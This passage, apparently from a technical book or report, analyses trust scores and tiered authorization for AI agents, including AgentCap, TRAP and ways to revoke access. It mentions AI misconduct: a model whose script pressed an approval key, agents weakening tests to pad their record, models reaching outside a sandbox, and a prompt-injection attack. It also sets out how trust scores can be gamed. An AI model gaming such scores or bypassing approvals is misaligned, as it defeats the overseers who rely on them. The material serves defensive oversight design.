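A rule that added a point for each clean job and took one away for each failure would keep promoting the bad model.

Demoting an agent limits the damage it can do, but there is no reason to expect it to behave better afterwards. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that agents don't respond to career or reputation as employees do. This limits the comparison with employees suggested by Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework*, which names its levels after jobs, from Intern to Principal.

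Schemes also differ in how much evidence they require before restricting an agent. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which concerns agents that run computer networks, a pattern of human overrides triggers a review that may lead to demotion. The agent could keep its access during the review. If that access could do serious harm, the company should suspend it first and restore it if the review finds no problem.

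### Counting a reviewer's corrections

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe an agent that learns one professional's way of working. It has a separate tier for each skill, and the evidence for promotion is how often the professional has to correct it. For a window W of consecutive outputs, the correction rate is

ρ(W) = corrected outputs / all outputs in W

The agent moves up a tier when

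ρ(W now) < ρ(W three windows ago), and ρ(W now) ≤ τ, and Q, and H

Here τ is a fixed limit on the correction rate. Q means that enough of the outputs reach a minimum quality score, and it applies only if the company has a validated way to score them. H means that a person has authorized the promotion and the system has recorded it. The system demotes the agent automatically, without authorization, when the correction rate rises above a second limit or when its uncertainty is too high because the work looks unlike what the agent has seen before.

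Suppose the company uses windows of 50 bug fixes and a limit of 5%. Developers correct 6 fixes in the first window, then 5, 3 and 2. The rate has fallen from 12% to 4%, so the agent qualifies and waits for a signature. An agent that needed no corrections in any window would fail the first condition because its rate didn't fall, so the company should waive that condition for a model that has stayed under the limit throughout.

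A low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer is inattentive, which is a harder problem. If the agent always gets 8% of its fixes wrong and the developer at first catches 90% of the errors, the correction rate is 7.2%. If the developer catches only 40% months later, the rate falls to 3.2%, and the agent meets both conditions on the correction rate without having improved. Anthropic's test of permission prompts found a similar decline within a single session.

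Weber and Taneja acknowledge the problem and recommend occasionally planting errors to check the reviewer. If the developer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the company can divide 3.2% by 0.4 to estimate the true rate at 8%. With so few planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. The calculation also works only if planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practitioner's book, suggests also looking at what happens after approval. If reviewers approve more changes without modification but developers have to roll back more of them, the agent shouldn't be promoted. The book mentions one published starting rule, promotion at about 95% unmodified approvals, and notes that no measurement supports the number.

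The correction rate is least useful at the top tier, where the professional steps in only for exceptions and so makes few of the corrections that would demote the agent. The software company avoids this problem in tier 4 only as long as a developer actually checks the work after every 20 reports.

Weber and Taneja's pilot used a model judge to score the agent's output under different techniques. It didn't test whether the promotion rule picks the right agents.

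### AgentCap's trust score

AgentCap, the system that issues a token for each tool call, updates trust without a reviewer. Each agent has a score t between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8 and changes after every call:

after a normal call: t′ = t + 0.01 × (1 − t)

after an anomaly: t′ = 0.7 × t

A call is an anomaly if the policy engine refuses it, or if it runs and the surrounding software labels it anomalous. Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses write access after the second anomaly and all access after the third, when AgentCap puts it in a sandbox. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings. AgentCap sandboxed the agent after 1 to 10 anomalies, depending on the combination, and the legitimate request in each trial still went through.

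Each normal call closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After three anomalies the gap is 0.726, and a score of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of 0.2, so the number of normal calls n needed to recover satisfies

0.726 × 0.99^n = 0.2

which gives 129 calls. A sandboxed agent can't get tokens, so someone would presumably have to release it first. After that, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would regain its original score in about a quarter of a day. From a single anomaly it recovers in 79 calls. Any normal call counts, so an agent that tried to pay a thief could regain the score needed for payments by looking up 79 balances.

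The score also tolerates a steady stream of failures. Suppose an agent has one anomaly in every 100 calls, and let x be its score just after an anomaly. The next 99 normal calls shrink the gap to about 0.37 × (1 − x), and then another anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7. Once the pattern settles,

x = 0.7 × [1 − 0.37 × (1 − x)]

so x is about 0.60. The score climbs to 0.85 before each anomaly and drops back to 0.60 after it. Since even 0.56 doesn't cost an agent its write access, this agent never triggers containment. At 500 calls a day, it could have five anomalies a day indefinitely. With evenly spaced anomalies and the sample policy's threshold of 0.3, an agent would need one in about every 21 calls to end up in the sandbox.

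In other cases the rule is too harsh. AgentCap's sample grant for sending money requires a score of 0.8, so one refused call takes that permission away. If the agent then retries a legitimate payment, the engine refuses because the score is too low, and that refusal lowers the score again. After the first refusal, two retries are enough to sandbox the agent. A company that uses such a score shouldn't count refusals that the score caused.

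To catch the steady failures, the company could also count anomalies over the last 1,000 calls and demote the agent if there are more than five. The agent that fails once in 100 calls would have ten. An agent that fails at random once in 1,000 calls would exceed the limit in about 0.06% of 1,000-call windows. The count should leave out trivial refusals, because a request for a missing permission isn't comparable to a leak.

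### Sudden and gradual decline

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, studied a rule called TRAP that combines several signals. At regular intervals it receives estimates of trust T, stability S and risk R, each between 0 and 1, and computes a readiness score:

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

The score supports one of six levels of authority. Below 0.20 it supports level 0, and each of the edges at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 adds a level. At each reading, TRAP takes the first of these steps that applies:

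1. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last reading, lower the agent at once to the level its score supports, unless it is already there or below.
2. If the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current band, count the reading. After three such readings in a row, raise the agent by one level.
3. Otherwise, keep the level and set the count back to zero.

For example, an agent with trust of 0.8, stability of 0.8 and risk of 0.2 has a readiness of 0.60 and works at level 3. If trust then falls to 0.5, stability falls to 0.6 and risk rises to 0.7, readiness drops by 0.31 to 0.29, so TRAP moves the agent straight to level 1. Even if readiness returns to 0.60 at the next reading, the agent needs three readings to reach level 2 and three more to reach level 3.

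If the same decline takes ten readings, readiness drops by 0.031 each time. No single drop exceeds 0.10, so the agent stays at level 3 although its readiness supports only level 1. It would stay there even if readiness kept falling this slowly to zero.

Shihab and colleagues ran TRAP and other rules on 100 simulated histories, each with a 20-interval period when the agent's condition got worse. They counted the intervals in which the agent held more authority than its readiness supported. The symmetric rule in the table needs three readings in a row to move the agent in either direction, and moves it one level at a time.

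| Rule | Sudden drop | Decline over 5 intervals | Over 10 | Over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level never changes | 19.9 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 15.4 |
| Symmetric | 9.8 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| TRAP | 0.8 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 15.9 |

TRAP performs very well after a sudden drop, but in the two slowest declines it did not lower the agent's level in any of the 100 histories, so it did no better than leaving the level alone. After the sudden drop, TRAP restored authority in 10.7 intervals on average, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule, but more of its increases came while trust was still below 0.60.

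The signals were synthetic, the levels carried no permissions, and no real agent took part, so the numbers won't transfer to a company's agent. The flaw would still affect a real agent because it follows from the rule itself. Gradual decline also seems quite likely in practice. A switch to a weaker model is sudden, but over time bug reports can become harder and an agent's notes to itself can fill with mistakes.

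Shihab and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, adding a second trigger based on how low readiness is. For instance, the rule could also lower the agent to the level its score supports after three consecutive readiness readings below its current band. In the ten-step decline above, the agent would move to level 2 at the sixth reading and to level 1 at the eleventh. It would have excess authority in 4 of 20 readings, compared with 17 under TRAP.

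The second trigger also causes more mistaken demotions. If noise pushes a healthy agent's readiness below its band in 10% of readings, independently each time, three low readings in a row will happen about once in 1,100 readings. Some of those agents won't regain their level. For example, an agent whose readiness is usually 0.52 can hold level 3, but after a mistaken demotion it needs 0.55 to return. A person should therefore review any demotion from the second trigger and be able to reverse it.

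Comparing two agents by their TRAP levels can also be misleading. In the simulation, agents with the same readiness of 0.536 could hold level 0 or level 3, depending on their history. Even if its readiness stayed at 0.536, the agent at level 0 would rise only to level 2. A company should record the current evidence next to the level instead of treating the level as a summary of that evidence.

### Events that should reset trust

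A trust score based on past calls can't reflect a change that makes those calls irrelevant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that after a change to the model version, the prompts or the harness, the agent's record no longer settles whether it can be trusted.

Shajari separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies. A test that the company ran properly in September is still valid for the September model, but it doesn't apply to the model that replaced it. Evidence can also stop applying when the agent's model, tools and credentials haven't changed. In Shajari's example, the tests of a trading agent rely on certain assumptions about market volatility. When a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the agent gets lower limits or needs a person's approval.

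Resetting everything after each change would leave the company with little time for anything but testing. Shajari's system records which evidence depends on which conditions and re-evaluates only what a change affects. A small company can do roughly the same with a table:

| Event | What no longer applies | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every test result | Starts it in tier 1 and keeps the old version working until the new one passes |
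| Changed prompt or harness | Possibly every test result | Moves the agent to tier 2 until it passes all the tests again |
| New or changed tool | Results on tool choice and planted instructions | Withholds that tool until the agent passes those tests with it |
| New class of attack | Results on planted instructions | Gives the agent only bug reports from the company's own developers until it passes tests with the new attack |
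| Serious incident | The record for that kind of failure, at least | Suspends every agent on that model until someone has found the cause and tested a fix |

Even a small prompt change belongs on this list. In Anthropic's Siren tests, Claude models were far less likely to reach outside the sandbox when the prompt described its limits. Someone who deletes those lines to shorten the prompt could undo most of that improvement.

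Small changes can also add up in a way that TRAP misses. If the company compares each prompt only with the previous one, ten harmless-looking edits may produce a prompt nobody has tested. It should instead compare the current configuration with the last one that passed every test.

*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, automatically demotes an agent when repeated tests or production data show that a measure has passed its limit, and gives a model upgrade as an example of a cause. This detects a bad upgrade after performance has worsened. Starting the new version in tier 1 is safer and causes little disruption, because the old version can keep working in the meantime. The company has to begin testing before the provider retires the old version.

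A new class of attack calls for a reset even if it hasn't been used against the company. For example, Claude had a clean result in an injection test commissioned by Anthropic, but Rehberger later reported a successful attack on Opus 5.

A serious incident needs its own rule because a trust score can recover from it too easily. If an agent with AgentCap's starting score of 0.8 deleted a production database, the deletion would count as one anomaly and lower the score to 0.56, and 79 normal calls would bring it back to 0.8. The software company could count any action that scores 7 or more on its damage scale as serious. It could also count attempts at such actions that only a barrier stopped, since the model chose the same action even though it did no damage.

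AgentCap also keeps a separate score for each agent, so an incident with one copy of a model leaves the other copies' scores unchanged, even though they are likely to fail on the same input. The company should therefore suspend every agent that runs the model, not just the one that failed. A period without another incident isn't enough reason to restore their access, especially if they had no access during that time.

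### Who may change a tier

In Weber and Taneja's framework, only a person can authorize a promotion. The choice of person matters because a developer whose work would go faster has a reason to approve promotions too readily, while the person responsible for the database would have to deal with a leak. At the software company, tiers 3 and 4 widen access to customers' orders, so the person responsible for the database should approve promotions to those tiers. Any employee should be able to suspend an agent, since a mistaken suspension does little harm.

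The gateway also has to keep the old tier in place until someone signs the promotion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a queue built to hold certain actions until a person approved them. An audit found that some scripts carried on without approval when a component was missing. The company can test its own gateway by refusing a promotion on purpose and confirming that the old tier still applies. The book also recommends asking reviewers to predict which resources an action will affect, and how to reverse it, before they see the answer. A reviewer who can't do this for actions in the new tier isn't ready to sign the promotion.

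The agent must not be able to edit its own tier. If it could, an attacker who hijacked it would raise the tier first and escape every limit that depends on it. Even without an attacker, an agent may remove an obstacle to finish its task, like the early Mythos Preview version whose script pressed the approval key. Jiang and colleagues want the software that runs the agent to enforce changes of tier, so that a skill can't raise its own tier through its description. The software company should keep its tier table with the gateway, outside the microVM, and not in the repository, because the agent's job is to edit the repository.

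An agent can also change its tier indirectly by influencing the evidence. Shajari requires that decisions about evidence, as well as policy and the record of authority, stay out of reach of the parts of the system the agent controls. A coding agent writes tests, so if promotion depended on how many of its changes pass the repository's tests, it could improve its record by weakening those tests. The company should keep the promotion tests where the agent can't read or edit them, and have the harness write the log. It should also count successes only on the kind of action the higher tier would allow, or the record will consist mostly of easy work.

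### Revoking access in the middle of a task

Changing a tier in the table doesn't stop work that has already begun. Suppose the company demotes its coding agent halfway through a bug report. The agent may still hold a valid token, a helper may hold another, and a push may be waiting in a queue.

Shajari numbers each state of the agent's authority so that a gateway can reject actions approved under an earlier state. For example, a trading agent's order is approved under number 41 and placed in a queue. While the order waits, new evidence reduces the agent's authority, and the number advances to 42. The gateway then rejects the order because its approval carries the old number. In tests with a simulated broker, the gateway rejected such orders before they reached the broker.

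The stop controls in agent frameworks are less reliable. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several common frameworks. CrewAI has time and iteration limits but no way to stop or cancel a run. OpenAI's Agents SDK can cancel a run, but it doesn't stop a tool that is running synchronously (with the program waiting for it to finish). In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received messages keep working after a stop request.

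*Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested six frameworks and found actions that took effect after the software had acknowledged a cancellation. In LlamaIndex Workflows, for instance, a separate thread kept working after the run was cancelled and completed its action. An operator who sees "cancelled" therefore can't assume that the run will have no further effects.

Revoking the agent's credential isn't enough. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that the agent may have already used it to create another credential, schedule a job or start an operation at an outside service that won't check it again. Their procedure first stops the system from issuing anything new under the old authority. It then has each service that can cause an effect refuse whatever still relies on that authority, which they call a fence. Finally, it accounts for everything the services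 accepted before their fences were up. If a service can't report what it accepted, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't make it a success.

In the test suite, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through in the two runs that used only cancellation and in a run that retired the old authority without fences. The runs that retired the old authority and used fences blocked it. The suite shows that the order of steps works, but it used no real outside services, so it doesn't show whether any particular provider supports fences.

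The company can follow the same order for its coding agent:

1. Lower the tier at the gateway and advance the number, so that no new token carries the old access.
2. Have the gateway and the Git proxy refuse every request with the old number, including requests from helpers and queues.
3. Pause the microVM and keep a copy for the investigation.
4. List every push and order lookup that went through before step 2, and have a developer check them.
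5. Hold back any of the agent's changes that are waiting for a merge.

The second step is easy to get wrong when agents delegate. Tomašev and colleagues propose an automatic circuit breaker that cancels active tokens along the whole delegation chain as soon as an agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitor flags its behavior. AgentCap's chain checks and short-lived tokens provide most of what the circuit breaker needs. Short lifetimes also limit the damage if a cancellation message gets lost.

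None of this reverses what the agent has already done. Stopping can also cause harm if it leaves a job half finished. The coding agent can safely stop at any point, because its unfinished edits stay on its own branch. An agent moving records from one production table to another might leave some in neither if it is stopped partway. For that kind of job, the company should decide beforehand which steps have to run together and who will complete or reverse them if the agent loses its access. That person should already have the necessary credentials, to avoid having to request them during an incident.
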